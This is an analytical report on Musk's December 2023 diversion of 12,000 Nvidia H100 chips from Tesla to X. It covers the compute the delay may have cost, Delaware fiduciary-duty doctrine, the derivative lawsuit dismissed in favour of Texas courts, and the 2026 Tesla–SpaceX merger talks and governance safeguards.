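In an internal memo that December, Nvidia staff wrote that Musk was "redirecting 12k of shipped H100 GPUs originally slated for Tesla to X instead", because he wanted X's cluster to come first. In exchange, Tesla would get the chips from "original X orders of 12k H100 slated for Jan and June". *Musk asks Nvidia to ship AI chips booked for Tesla to X* (Malik, 2024) reproduces both passages, neither of which mentions a payment to Tesla for the delay.

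The memo, as quoted, doesn't show how many of the 12,000 replacement chips were due in January and how many in June. Tesla's wait could therefore have been anywhere from about one month, if nearly all were due in January, to about six, if nearly all were due in June. Taken literally, "shipped" means that the chips had already left the factory and Nvidia only had to change the address, but the staff may have used the word loosely for chips that were ready to ship.

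X had a use for a cluster of this size. Epoch AI (2026) describes a data centre in Atlanta with 11,000 H100s and about 1,448 older Nvidia A100s. The data centre appears in a bond document for X from 23 January 2024. The number and date fit the memo well, but the description does not connect the Atlanta chips to Tesla's order.

### What Tesla's investors heard in April

On 23 April 2024 Musk told investors that Tesla had about 35,000 H100s at work and expected to have about 85,000 for training alone by the end of the year. "We are, at this point, no longer training constrained," he said, according to Rev's transcript, *Tesla Q1 2024 Earnings Conference Call* (2024). Automotive Dive later pointed out that he did not mention the swap on the call. Five days after the call, he wrote on X that Tesla would spend around $10 billion on AI that year.

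In an email from late April, Nvidia employees wrote that the $10 billion "conflicts with bookings and FY 2025 forecasts", according to Data Center Dynamics. (Nvidia's 2025 financial year ended in January 2025.) They also mentioned Tesla's job cuts, which could further delay the supercomputer Tesla was building at its Texas factory. Tesla had just announced that it would lay off more than 10% of its staff. Sources told Electrek that those laid off included several people who worked on the Texas data centre, among them the site's director of infrastructure.

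The conflict that Nvidia's staff saw may have been smaller than it sounds. CNBC valued the 12,000 redirected chips at more than $500 million, or about $42,000 each. At that price, the 50,000 chips Tesla still needed to reach its target would cost about $2.1 billion, so Tesla could reach it with orders far below $10 billion.

Musk explained in June that about half of the $10 billion was for Tesla's internal work, mainly Dojo, a supercomputer with Tesla's own chips, and the computers and sensors in its cars. Nvidia hardware made up about two-thirds of the cost of a training cluster. Two-thirds of the remaining $5 billion is about $3.3 billion, which fits his estimate that Tesla would buy $3 billion to $4 billion of Nvidia products. He had hinted in his April post that the figure covered more than training chips by writing "combined training and inference AI", but investors got the breakdown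 only after the emails became public. Press accounts of the emails don't include the size of Tesla's bookings, so outsiders can't check whether the bookings matched even the lower figure.

### CNBC's report and Musk's reply

CNBC published its story on 4 June 2024, and other news organisations relied on its quotations from the emails. Their headlines often mixed what Nvidia's staff had written with what CNBC concluded from it.

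| Point | Basis |
|---|---|
| Nvidia redirected 12,000 H100s from Tesla to X | December memo; Musk confirmed the redirection |
| X's January and June orders would go to Tesla | December memo |
| Musk's public statements did not match Tesla's bookings | Email from late April |
| Tesla would get over $500 million of processors months late | CNBC's inference |
| How many replacement chips were due in January and how many in June | Unknown |
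| Whether Nvidia delivered them on those dates | Unknown |
| How X and xAI shared the redirected chips | Unknown |

CNBC reported a delay of months, which is right for the chips due in June but overstates the planned delay for those due in January. Its $500 million figure is plausible as the value of the chips ordered, but Tesla did not lose that amount, because it was still due to receive the same number of H100s.

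xAI's part in the affair is uncertain. The quoted memo names only X. According to Bloomberg News' *Musk gives explanation for why chips diverted from Tesla to X* (2024), Musk confirmed that chips had gone to both companies. xAI already used spare capacity in X's data centres, so it could have benefited even if X owned every chip. Other emails that CNBC obtained concerned Musk's efforts to find GPUs for a very large xAI cluster, but this was a separate purchase.

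Musk replied on X the same day that Tesla had "no place" where it could switch the chips on, and that without the swap they would have ended up in a warehouse. He added that the southern extension of the Texas factory was almost complete and would hold 50,000 H100s.

Critics asked why Tesla had ordered expensive chips it couldn't use. Hetzner (2024), in *Elon Musk admits diverting Tesla’s AI chips to his other companies*, suggests that H100s were in such demand that Musk couldn't risk passing up a delivery slot. This is a good explanation, since chips are often due before their building is ready. It also means the order is poor evidence that Tesla was ready for the chips in December.

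### Did Tesla have anywhere to put them?

Tesla would have needed a lot of spare power to run the redirected chips. The H100s alone can draw 8.4 megawatts, and complete servers draw much more. Epoch AI puts the computing equipment at X's slightly smaller Atlanta site at 17 megawatts.

Tesla's Texas extension was not ready in the summer of 2024. In June, Electrek (2024) reported that the 100-megawatt cluster there had fallen behind schedule and that Tesla was now aiming for August. Around the same time, Teslarati described a huge cooling system still under construction on the building's second floor. In July, Tesla's *Q2 2024 Update* (2024) called the extension "nearing completion". Musk showed off the cluster in late August under the name Cortex, but Electrek wrote on 26 August that it was not ready yet.

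Tesla's *Form 8-K* (2024), filed on 23 October, gives the first figure for working chips in Texas. Tesla was training on 29,000 H100s there and expected to have 50,000 by the end of the month. It also reported that its total training compute had grown by over 75% in the third quarter. Tesla started the quarter with about 35,000 chips, so it added roughly 26,000, and most of the 29,000 must have been running by 30 September. Tesla's reports don't give the day the site got power, but the first large group of chips probably started up in September or shortly before.

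Chips delivered to Texas in December 2023 would therefore have waited about nine months for that building. Even the replacement chips due in June would have arrived about three months too early.

Tesla had other places to run accelerators, however. According to Tesla's *Q1 2024 Update* (2024), its training compute grew by more than 130% in the first quarter. If the result was the 35,000 chips that Musk mentioned in April, Tesla had started the year with about

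35,000 ÷ 2.3 ≈ 15,000.

In the months after the swap, Tesla switched on roughly 20,000 chips, far more than the 12,000 it had given up. It spent $1.0 billion on AI infrastructure that quarter, enough to buy about 20,000 chips at CNBC's price. Data Center Dynamics noticed that Tesla's slides counted "H100 equivalent GPUs", so the total may include other processors. Tesla may also have switched on a few of the chips in April. But these corrections would have to be very large to reduce the total to zero.

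Musk's explanation can still be right if those 20,000 chips filled all of Tesla's space. Tesla's later figures give this some support. If the Texas site, with its 29,000 chips, accounted for all the growth in the third quarter, then Tesla had at most about 39,000 chips at the end of June (29,000 ÷ 0.75) and had added very few since April. One would expect this if its older sites were full, but also if Tesla had plenty of space and was short of chips because X had taken some of them.

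Musk's remarks don't settle whether Tesla needed the chips. In late March he wrote that Tesla was "no longer AI training compute constrained". Hetzner says this could suggest that Tesla had earlier had working infrastructure but too few chips. In that case, 12,000 more H100s in December would have been very useful. But a lack of powered buildings would have held back training just as much. The March post also makes it less likely that Tesla badly needed the chips due in June.

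Tesla could perhaps have found space elsewhere. Musk evidently expected X to have room for 12,000 H100s, and Tesla could in principle have kept its chips and rented that room. Whether Tesla had "no place" for them therefore depended partly on which company Musk wanted to supply first. The expected delivery date also affected the building schedule to some extent, since managers who expect chips in June have less reason to hurry in January. But there is no sign that Musk delayed the Texas project on purpose, and Electrek reported that he cancelled other Tesla projects to free construction workers for it.

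By the end of 2024, Tesla had roughly the computing power that Musk had promised. Tesla's *Q4 and FY 2024 Update* (2025) reports that the company finished installing about 50,000 H100s in Texas in the fourth quarter. If the 35,000 from April were still running, the total was about 85,000, which was his target. Tesla also reported that its training compute grew by over 400% during the year, which would bring the total from 15,000 chips to at least about 75,000. Nvidia's staff had either been too pessimistic in April or seen only the orders that Tesla had placed by then.

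### What the delay cost in computing power

A late chip costs its owner computing power only for the time in which the owner could have run it. Let *A* be the date on which the original chips would have arrived, *B* the date on which the replacements arrive, and *R* the date on which a powered building is ready. A chip can start work once both the chip and the building are there, so

time lost = max(*B*, *R*) − max(*A*, *R*).

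If the building is ready only after the replacements arrive, both terms equal *R* and the loss is zero, because the original chips would also have sat unused until the building was ready.

At about 989 trillion operations per second and 40% use, 12,000 H100s perform

12,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 2.59 million seconds ≈ 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP

in 30 days. Over six months, the total is 7.4 × 10^25 FLOP. The table gives Tesla's loss for three dates on which it might have had power for the chips, in units of 10^25 FLOP.

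| Power ready by | All replacements in January | Half in January, half in June | All replacements in June |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 1.2 | 4.3 | 7.4 |
| March 2024 | 0 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| September 2024 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The bottom row applies if Tesla could have used the chips only in Texas, and the top row applies if it had enough unused power elsewhere from the start. Both months appear in the memo, so the true figure for any date lies between the outer columns.

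The largest possible loss, 7.4 × 10^25 FLOP, is about what Tesla's 35,000 active chips could do in two months. A delay of a few weeks could have hurt Tesla's research more at the beginning of 2024 than in May, because 12,000 more H100s would have increased Tesla's computing power by about 80% in December but by only a third in April.

Tesla's actual loss was probably well below the maximum. Some of the 20,000 chips it switched on early in the year may have been the January replacements from X. If so, Tesla had room for them and could perhaps have used the original chips a few weeks sooner. Waiting for the June replacements did Tesla no harm if its older sites were full by spring, which is plausible but unproven. These figures don't measure any delay to Tesla's software, because release dates also depend on its data, its engineers and whether their ideas worked.

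The early delivery slot could have been worth money even if Tesla lost zero FLOP. At about $2 per chip-hour, a typical rent at the time, 12,000 H100s would bring in $17 million in 30 days and $104 million in 180 days. Tesla would have had to find a building and electricity first, and much of the rent would have paid for them. Still, a company that urgently needed the chips might have paid Tesla for its place in the queue, but Tesla got X's later places instead.

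The delay may also have saved Tesla some money. If Tesla paid on delivery, it kept up to $500 million for up to six months longer, which at 5% interest is worth about $12 million. The cash was useful because Tesla spent $2.5 billion more than it took in during the first quarter of 2024. Chips delivered later also stay new for longer, but that is a small advantage to a company that needs computing power immediately.

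### Senator Warren's letter to the board

On 8 August 2024, two months after some Tesla shareholders sued Musk and the board over xAI, Warren wrote to Robyn Denholm, the chair of Tesla's board. She argued that the board appeared to be neglecting its duty to deal with Musk's conflicts of interest, and that redirecting the chips looked like a misuse of Tesla's resources.

Warren did not believe the story about the warehouse. She thought it contradicted Musk's other statements, especially his plan to go from 35,000 to 85,000 chips. In her view, he had knowingly put X ahead of Tesla, exaggerated Tesla's AI projects to impress investors, or both.

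Another possibility is that Tesla had no room for 12,000 chips in December 2023 but still needed 50,000 more by December 2024, when its new building would be finished. The reports Tesla published after Warren wrote her letter fit this pattern. Musk's explanation is harder to reconcile with his remark in 2023 that Tesla would take chips as fast as Nvidia could deliver them. He may have expected the building to be ready sooner, or he may have been exaggerating.

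Warren asked Denholm ten questions and requested answers by 23 August. She wanted to know whether the reports were accurate, whether the board had investigated, what it had found about Musk's duties to Tesla, and whether it had done anything as a result. She also asked about any formal or informal agreements between Tesla and X or xAI, and about the board's safeguards against conflicts of interest. She wrote that the answers would help her judge whether the SEC or another regulator should step in.

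Denholm had already commented on the affair in a CNBC interview on 6 June, two days after Musk confirmed the redirection. Warren quotes her as claiming that "it's not true". Denholm may have been denying something narrower, such as that the redirection had harmed Tesla, but the quotation is too short to tell. Warren also complained that she never received a reply to a similar letter from December 2022 about Musk's purchase of Twitter and his use of Tesla's resources there.

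A single senator can't force a company to answer such a letter. But Tesla's directors could check whether Musk's explanation was true by asking when the replacement chips arrived and how much unused power each Tesla site had in December 2023.

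## Did the redirection wrong Tesla's shareholders, and who can decide?

No court has decided whether Musk wronged Tesla's shareholders by letting X take delivery of 12,000 H100s ahead of Tesla. Some shareholders sued within ten days of the news, but judges have so far considered only which state's courts should hear the case. If a court rules on that question, the computing power Tesla lost may matter less than who made the decision, what he stood to gain, and whether anyone independent agreed to it.

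### What Musk owed to Tesla

Tesla was a Delaware corporation in December 2023, so Delaware law determines what Musk owed it. As a director and chief executive, he had a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act in the company's interest. That duty included loyalty, which forbade him to put his own interests, or another company's, ahead of Tesla's. In *Weinberger v. UOP* (1983), the Delaware Supreme Court held that a person who serves two companies owes full loyalty to each.

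One person can usually be loyal to both Tesla and X, because what helps one rarely hurts the other, but only one of them can have a scarce delivery slot. Musk also stood to gain more from each dollar X gained than he lost from each dollar Tesla lost. He held 13% of Tesla in June 2024, according to a Reuters report cited by Warren, so a dollar lost by Tesla cost him 13 cents. He owned most of X, so a dollar gained there was worth more than 50 cents to him.

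Having a motive does not by itself make Musk's decision a breach of duty, however. His best argument is that a loyal chief executive with no stake in X might have agreed to the same swap, because Tesla had nowhere to run the chips. The best reply is that such an executive would have asked X for something in return for Tesla's waiting. Delaware courts can also make a disloyal director hand over his profit even when the company has lost nothing, so proof that the chips would have sat in a warehouse might not end the case.

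### Was the delivery slot a corporate opportunity?

The corporate opportunity doctrine, part of the duty of loyalty, bars directors and officers from taking business that belongs to their company. The classic case is *Guth v. Loft* (1939). Charles Guth ran Loft, a chain of candy stores with soda fountains. In 1931 he took an opportunity to acquire the bankrupt Pepsi-Cola business for himself, and he built it up with Loft's money, staff and premises. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld an order that gave his Pepsi shares to Loft.

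*Broz v. Cellular Information Systems* (1996) had the opposite outcome. Robert Broz was a director of Cellular Information Systems and also owned a mobile phone company. When a seller offered him a licence for part of Michigan, he bought it for his own company. The court sided with Broz because Cellular Information Systems had recently come out of bankruptcy, was selling licences of its own, and couldn't afford another. It held that he didn't have to formally present the offer to the Cellular Information Systems board, although doing so would have given him some protection.

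Courts weigh four conditions from these cases together. Applied to Tesla's place in Nvidia's queue, they give each side something to work with.

| Condition | Best argument for the shareholders | Best argument for Musk |
|---|---|---|
| The company could afford the opportunity | Tesla had already ordered the chips | Money was no use without a powered building |
| It was in the company's line of business | Tesla trained its driving software on H100s | Little to say |
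| The company had an interest in it or expected to get it | Nvidia had reserved the chips for Tesla | Nvidia may serve others first if a customer isn't ready |
| Taking it put the director in conflict with the company | X got chips early that Tesla had queued for | Tesla got X's later chips, so the swap suited both |

Tesla's lack of a building for its chips is less of an obstacle than Cellular Information Systems' lack of money in *Broz*. That company could do nothing with a licence it couldn't pay for, but Tesla might have rented space for the chips or charged X for the earlier delivery. Musk would answer that data centres with enough spare power were as scarce as the chips. A court would need to know what Tesla's staff looked for and found in December 2023.

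The doctrine doesn't fit the slot perfectly, because courts developed it for new business opportunities and Tesla had already placed its order. The shareholders could argue more simply that the slot was Tesla's asset and that Musk used it for X. They would then not have to prove that Tesla could afford the chips or had a business use for them, though the swap's effect on Tesla would still matter for damages.

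### Ordinary judgement or self-dealing?

Under the business judgment rule, judges presume that a company's leaders informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed that they were serving the company. Shareholders who can't overcome this presumption lose unless the decision had no rational purpose. The timing of a chip delivery is the kind of decision the rule protects. If a Tesla manager with no stake in X had asked Nvidia to wait because the Texas building was late, a lawsuit over the delay would have had almost no chance.

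The business judgment presumption doesn't protect a decision-maker who has a large personal stake on the other side of a transaction. According to Nvidia's memo, Musk put X's cluster first. A judge who accepted that account would probably apply the much stricter test of entire fairness, under which Musk would have to prove both fair dealing and a fair price. Fair dealing covers who proposed the swap, who negotiated for Tesla and what its directors knew. The burden of proof matters because most of the evidence is in the companies' own emails.

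Musk has passed this test before. In 2016 Tesla bought SolarCity, which he chaired and partly owned, without an independent committee to negotiate the deal. A Delaware judge criticised his involvement but ruled in 2022 that Tesla had paid a fair price, and the state's Supreme Court upheld the ruling in 2023.

A fair price for the swap would be what an unrelated company would have paid to get its chips one to six months sooner. Renting the chips for that long would have cost roughly $17 million to $104 million, but such a company would probably have paid less, because rent also covers buildings and electricity. Musk could argue that the right price was close to zero, since Tesla couldn't sell its place in the queue without Nvidia's consent. The shareholders could point out that Nvidia readily consented when the chips went to X.

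Entire fairness also applies to deals with a controlling shareholder, and lawyers have argued for years about whether Musk is one. In January 2024, Kathaleen McCormick, the chief judge of Delaware's Court of Chancery, found that he had controlled the process that produced his 2018 pay package, although he held only about 22% of Tesla's shares. The Delaware Supreme Court restored the package in December 2025. According to the law firm Nelson Mullins, the justices found that cancelling it was the wrong remedy and had "varying views" on whether anyone was liable.

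By then, a Delaware law passed in March 2025 had narrowed the definition of a controller so far that Musk would not have qualified, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Fight Over Musk’s Pay*. The state's Supreme Court has upheld the law, as Insurance Journal's *Delaware High Court Upholds Elon Musk-Led Overhaul of State’s Business Law* (2026) reports.

The new definition would help Musk less in a case over the chips than in one over his pay. Tesla's board approved the pay package, so its challengers had to show that he dominated the directors. If he ordered the chip swap himself, shareholders don't need to prove that he controlled the board. An executive with a stake on both sides of a deal still has to show that it was fair, or that informed directors or shareholders with no such stake approved it. Press accounts of the swap mention no such approval.

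### The lawsuit of June 2024

The chip claim reached court on 13 June 2024, nine days after CNBC's story, when the Cleveland Bakers and Teamsters Pension Fund and two individual investors, Daniel Hazen and Michael Giampietro, sued Musk and Tesla's directors in Delaware. The suit was derivative, meaning that the shareholders sued on Tesla's behalf and any damages would go to the company. If Musk had to pay Tesla $100 million, the pension fund would benefit only through its shares, and Musk would recover part of the money through his.

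In their complaint, investors accuse Musk of founding a competitor, xAI, and moving chips, employees and data to it from Tesla. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Is Taking Value From Tesla, Shareholder Suit Says* (2024) quotes them as calling it "preposterous" that a chief executive could do this with his board's evident approval.

The chip claim has the best public evidence, because Musk confirmed the redirection. The evidence for the claim about staff is more mixed. Several Tesla employees went to xAI, but employees are free to change jobs. Musk said that one of them, the machine-learning scientist Ethan Knight, had been about to join OpenAI, in which case Tesla would have lost him anyway. Warren quotes the investors' response that Musk treated the engineers of the two companies "as one and the same".

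The claim about data was the weakest when they filed it. They alleged "on information and belief" that xAI had taken data from Tesla without proper payment or intended to. Lawyers use this phrase when they suspect something but don't yet have direct proof. According to a newspaper report that Warren cites, some of xAI's investors expected Tesla's data to give xAI an advantage, but their expectation doesn't show that Tesla handed any over.

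Electrek (2024) reports that the shareholders want damages and Musk's stake in xAI, much as Loft received Guth's shares in Pepsi. The chips alone could hardly justify handing over the stake, because investors valued xAI at $24 billion in May 2024 and even the highest estimate of the chips' rental value, $104 million, is less than half a percent of that. To get the stake, the shareholders would have to show that xAI itself was an opportunity that belonged to Tesla.

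Musk's statements support the shareholders' case. In January 2024 he called Tesla "an AI/robotics company that appears to many to be a car company." That month, according to Quartz, he also wrote that he would prefer to build AI products outside Tesla unless he had about 25% of the votes. He left OpenAI's board in 2018, explaining that Tesla had begun competing with OpenAI for staff. OpenAI later said he had planned to build a rival to it inside Tesla.

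In April 2025, the defendants asked the court to dismiss the case. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Moves to Exit 11th-Hour Delaware Lawsuit by Tesla Investors* (2025), they argued that the investors had failed to show that Tesla had "any legitimate interest" in developing an AI chatbot. They described other complaints as attacks on "routine business judgments that yielded no unfair profit", and pointed to the enormous returns that Tesla's shareholders had earned.

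The argument about the chatbot is the most serious of these. A carmaker that needs AI for driving doesn't necessarily need a chatbot like Grok. Musk has also said that some of the best AI engineers would join a start-up but not a large company like Tesla. If that is true, Tesla might have been unable to build xAI's business itself, which would bring the case closer to *Broz*. The investors reply that Musk could have set up xAI as a subsidiary of Tesla. A subsidiary might have attracted the same engineers, though perhaps not on the same terms, since it can't offer the freedom or the shares of an independent start-up.

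High returns are a poor defence to the chip claim, because a shareholder whose investment doubles can still lose money on a particular unfair deal. The argument that the decision was a routine judgement is better, but it works only if Musk made the decision for Tesla's sake.

The claim against the other directors is harder to win than the one against Musk. Shareholders who accuse a board of failing to supervise an executive generally have to show bad faith, for example that the directors knew of wrongdoing and chose to ignore it. The public had known about the swap for only nine days when the investors sued. The directors may have learned of it earlier, but the investors would need emails or minutes to prove it.

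### Why a Delaware judge sent the shareholders to Texas

The chip suit was the last of three derivative suits that shareholders filed against Tesla's leaders in three weeks. On 24 May, an investor named Michael Perry accused Musk of insider trading. Rhode Island's public pension fund sued on 10 June, adding claims about xAI and the hiring of Tesla's staff. All three plaintiffs hurried because Tesla planned to leave Delaware.

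Tesla had announced on 17 April that it wanted to become a Texas corporation, with a bylaw that required shareholders to file derivative suits in Texas courts. Its existing bylaw required them to file in Delaware. Hours after the Cleveland fund sued on 13 June, the holders of 63% of Tesla's shares approved the move and the new bylaw. If Musk voted his 13% in favour, so did the holders of at least 57% of the shares he didn't own.

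The case then moved slowly, and McCormick did not hear arguments until October 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Musk Beats Lawsuits Filed in Delaware Just Before Texas Move* (2026) reports that she withdrew in spring 2026, after Musk's lawyers accused her of bias over a LinkedIn post she had apparently endorsed, and that she drew Scrabble tiles to pick a new judge. The case went to Vice Chancellor Bonnie David, who dismissed all three suits on 13 April.

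In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re Tesla, Inc. Derivative Litigation* (2026), the shareholders who sued argued that a court should apply the bylaw in force on the day they filed. David found that the authorities they cited mostly concerned a federal law on moving cases between federal courts. Courts in California and Massachusetts had enforced bylaws that companies adopted after a suit began, and she considered Tesla's position stronger because it had announced its bylaw before anyone sued and shareholders had adopted it before the defendants appeared in court.

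The shareholders also relied on a Delaware statute that preserves a company's existing obligations when it leaves the state. David answered that they had never had a permanent right to sue in Delaware, because anyone who buys shares accepts that the bylaws may change. Perry also relied on an agreement he had signed to see Tesla's internal records, which required him to bring any resulting suit only in Delaware. David held that the agreement's restriction bound Perry but not Tesla, which could give up its own right to a Delaware court.

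Finally, the shareholders argued that the bylaw was unjust because Texas law is less favourable to them and Tesla had misled investors about the move. "I will not second-guess Tesla stockholders' chosen forum," David wrote. She noted that nobody claimed Tesla had misled investors about the bylaw's effect on where they could sue.

David did not decide whether Musk or the directors had breached any duty. She also did not rule on the defendants' argument that the shareholders should first have asked Tesla's board to sue. Tesla accepted that Delaware law would still apply to events before the move, so a Texas judge would have to decide the chip claim under *Guth* and *Broz*.

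Legal scholars disagreed about the ruling. Benjamin Edwards of the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, found it sensible, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Move to Shift Tesla Cases to Texas Puts Pressure on Delaware* (2026). Ann Lipton of Colorado Law saw in it an attempt to escape political pressure. Jessica Erickson of the University of Richmond worried that a company asked for damaging documents might move to another state before anyone can sue. David's reasoning offers some protection against this because it relied on the early announcement and the shareholders' vote. Even the defendants agreed that a court might refuse to enforce a new bylaw after the parties had spent time and money on a case.

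### Who could bring the case in Texas?

Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Investors Look to Revive Final Delaware Cases Against Musk* (2026) reports that the shareholders appealed to the Delaware Supreme Court on 13 May 2026. The press had reported no decision by early December. It is unclear whether any of the shareholders has also sued in Texas as a precaution, but they have good reason to pursue the case in Delaware first.

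Since 2025, Texas has let companies restrict derivative suits to shareholders with at least 3% of the shares, and Tesla has adopted the limit, which is meant to keep out frivolous claims. Before Tesla's shares fell in December 2026, the company was worth $1.62 trillion, so a 3% stake would have cost about $49 billion. Musk, the main defendant, is the only individual who meets the threshold, according to Bloomberg Law. Index-fund managers such as Vanguard and BlackRock also control large blocks of shares, but they hardly ever bring such suits.

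The threshold also excludes small claims with merit. If the swap cost Tesla $100 million, a shareholder with 3% would gain $3 million from a complete victory, a trivial return on a $49 billion investment. A pension fund with far fewer shares would gain even less, but its lawyers have a reason to pursue the case because they can take a percentage of what they recover for Tesla. This arrangement produces some bad lawsuits, but it is also the main way small shareholders can challenge an executive.

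Nobody knows whether the 3% rule would bar the chip claim. A Texas court would apply Delaware law to the substance and its own rules to procedure. The pension fund can't sue if the 3% rule is procedural, but if the rule is substantive, Delaware law applies and sets no minimum. Lawrence Hamermesh of Widener University declined to predict how a court would rule. Christine Hurt of Southern Methodist University told Bloomberg Law that David might have seen the 3% rule differently from the forum bylaw, since nobody proposed the rule until almost a year after the suits began. But David's opinion doesn't bind a Texas judge on that point.

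Under Texas law, even an investor with enough shares must ask the board to sue before going to court. Independent directors can also end a case if they decide in good faith that it is bad for the company. In Delaware, shareholders can skip the request if they show that too many directors cannot judge it impartially.

Refiling might also let Musk use the new Delaware law. The 2025 changes exempt suits already pending in February 2025, including the chip suit. If the shareholders lose their appeal and start again in Texas, Musk could argue that the exemption no longer covers their suit. If he won that argument, they could no longer call him a controller and would have to rely on his role as an executive.

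Tesla's directors could get an answer fastest by investigating and, if necessary, demanding compensation. They don't need a court's permission, and they can see the delivery dates and emails. But they are defendants in the same case, so if they found that Musk took advantage of Tesla, that would also raise the question of what they knew.

### Closer ties since 2024

Musk's companies have become much more closely connected since the swap. In July 2024, "just to test the waters", he polled X users on whether Tesla should invest $5 billion in xAI. In March 2025 xAI merged with X, which put both companies that had reportedly received Tesla's chips under one owner. That November, Tesla's shareholders held a non-binding vote on investing in xAI. More shares favoured the investment than opposed it, but many abstained. In January 2026 Tesla agreed to invest about $2 billion, on what it said were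 the same terms as xAI's other investors.

Tesla's investment in xAI gave Tesla's shareholders a small part of xAI's gains, but far too little to resolve Musk's conflict of interest. Investors reportedly valued xAI at around $230 billion, so Tesla's stake was less than 1%. If Musk moved $100 million of value from Tesla to xAI, Tesla would get back less than $1 million.

SpaceX bought xAI the following month, and Tesla's stake in xAI became a small holding in SpaceX. The purchase also complicates the remedy that the Cleveland fund asked for, because Musk no longer has a separate xAI stake to hand over. A court that wanted to give Tesla the equivalent would have to work out how many of his SpaceX shares came from his xAI stake.

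Tesla and SpaceX are now jointly building Terafab, a chip plant in Texas, and Tesla used SpaceX technology in its redesigned Roadster, according to The Korea Times' *Tesla, SpaceX suddenly end mega-merger talks over valuation deadlock* (2026). Musk has called Terafab central to getting enough chips for both companies. A shared factory can spare them the wait for outside suppliers, but someone will have to decide whose chips it makes first. The owners of a joint plant can change its schedule among themselves, whereas the 2023 swap needed Nvidia's agreement.

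SpaceX has had public shareholders since June 2026. They could be harmed if Musk favoured Tesla, for instance by giving it wafers that SpaceX had paid for. But he still has mostly incentives to favour SpaceX, since he holds more than 80% of its votes and about a fifth of Tesla's stock.

### The merger talks of 2026

A merger would have ended the conflict between Tesla and SpaceX. With one set of shareholders, moving chips from cars to rockets or chatbots would no longer have benefited one group at the other's expense. But the merger price would have determined how much of the combined company each group received, so it would have divided all at once the value that Musk might otherwise shift in small steps.

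In October 2026, days after Musk called a merger a "good idea", Tesla and SpaceX revealed that they had set up special committees. These committees consist of directors with no stake in the other side, who negotiate in place of the full board and can refuse a deal. According to Law360's *SpaceX, Tesla Special Committees Review Potential Merger*, SpaceX's committee was to evaluate a combination, while Tesla's was to explore "deepening Tesla's relationship" with SpaceX, which could also have meant more joint projects without a merger.

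The talks ended on 7 December. Stumpf's *Tesla And SpaceX Aren't Merging After All* compares the companies' separate filings, in which Tesla named valuation as one of the obstacles and SpaceX cited "price and other terms". Both companies dissolved their committees. Tesla's shares fell by 12%, while SpaceX's hardly moved. Hopes of a merger had helped lift Tesla's shares by almost 10% over the previous two months, so the fall left them only about 3% below where they were before that rise (1.10 × 0.88 ≈ 0.97).

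Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment bank DA Davidson, told Reuters that Tesla's committee could reject the deal because Musk no longer controls Tesla. He added that the rejection might be a negotiating tactic. Shawn Campbell, an adviser at an investment firm that owns shares in both companies, saw the outcome as evidence of proper governance. The failed talks suggest that Tesla's committee was willing to disappoint Musk, who had publicly supported the merger. But outsiders haven't seen the offers, so they can't tell whether the committee protected Tesla's shareholders from a bad price or turned down a good one.

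A special committee can also be formally independent without acting independently. In October, the Delaware Court of Chancery stopped the internet company Cloudflare from changing its share structure to preserve its founders' control. Law360's *Del. Blocks Cloudflare Founder Control Recapitalization* reports that shareholders had a reasonable chance of proving that a special committee had tried to appease the founders. In the Tesla pay case, McCormick likewise found that Musk had "thick ties" to the directors who negotiated with him, and one former director said the board worked like a family company.

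### Would such safeguards work for chips?

The merger talks had more protection than the chip swap, as far as the public record shows.

| Safeguard | Chip swap, December 2023 | Merger talks, October to December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Recusal of the conflicted person | Musk ordered the swap | Musk said he stayed out, but publicly supported a merger |
| Independent approval | None reported | A special committee at each company |
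| Written allocation policy | None reported | Not needed for a one-off deal |
| Arm's-length price | Later chips in exchange, no reported payment | The committees negotiated and failed to agree |
| Disclosure | Leaked emails, about six months later | Company filings at the start and the end |

Recusal is easier in a merger than in daily business. Musk could leave the merger to directors and their bankers for two months. If he left all decisions about chips to others, they would fall to Tesla's engineers, who report to him. An engineer who knows that the chief executive wants X's cluster finished first may give up a delivery slot without being told to. Reuters found that Musk's public support for the merger also worried some people involved in the talks, who feared it could invite shareholder scrutiny and delay the process by several weeks. Recusal therefore needs to cover hints and public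 statements as well as votes.

Independent approval would have been more useful in December 2023. One or two directors without ties to X could probably have checked Musk's reasons within a few days. A special committee with its own bankers and lawyers would have been excessive for a delay of a few months. X could also have lost its chance at early chips while the committee deliberated.

A written allocation policy could save much of that time. Suppose Tesla and SpaceX each pay for half of Terafab, and the plant makes 100 wafers a month. One month, Tesla can use only 30 of its 50. A policy might let SpaceX take the other 20 automatically, provided that it pays the market price or returns 20 wafers by a fixed date. Independent directors would need to approve only the exceptions, such as a request for wafers that Tesla could use itself. They would also have to check the readiness reports, because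 a manager who wants to help SpaceX could understate what Tesla needs.

Such a policy could also harm Tesla's shareholders. Delaware and Texas both let a company give up in advance its claim to certain kinds of business opportunities. If Tesla's board adopted a policy that Musk's other companies always come first for AI chips, the next swap might be harder to challenge in court. What the policy says and who wrote it therefore matter more than whether Tesla has one.

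An arm's-length price is what unrelated companies would agree on. Delivery slots have no public market, but X and Tesla could have started from the rental rates for H100s. If X had paid Tesla even a few million dollars on that basis, Musk could have pointed to a calculation when the emails leaked. X could also have promised to pay Tesla for each week the June chips were late, which would have protected Tesla against the main risk of the exchange.

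This kind of deal can escape US disclosure rules. American companies must report transactions above $120,000 in which a director or executive has a material interest. But Tesla and X each had their own contracts with Nvidia, and Nvidia only changed where the chips went. A lawyer could argue that Tesla and X never made a transaction with each other, although Tesla gave up something that X wanted. Tesla's board could close this gap by requiring staff to report to it any change of delivery dates that benefits another of Musk's companies. The directors would then learn of a swap before the chips shipped, while they could still refuse it or ask for payment.

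## Do chips made for China come out of American supply?

Since January 2026, a company that wants to sell advanced accelerators to China has had to certify that the sale will not leave American customers short of chips. Whether it can do so truthfully depends largely on when the chips were made. Producing an H200 in 2026 uses memory and factory time that could have gone into a better chip for an American buyer, while selling one from existing inventory does not.

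### The rule of January 2026

American officials used to refuse licences to export H200 chips to China by default. The US Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), replaced this policy with a case-by-case review in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

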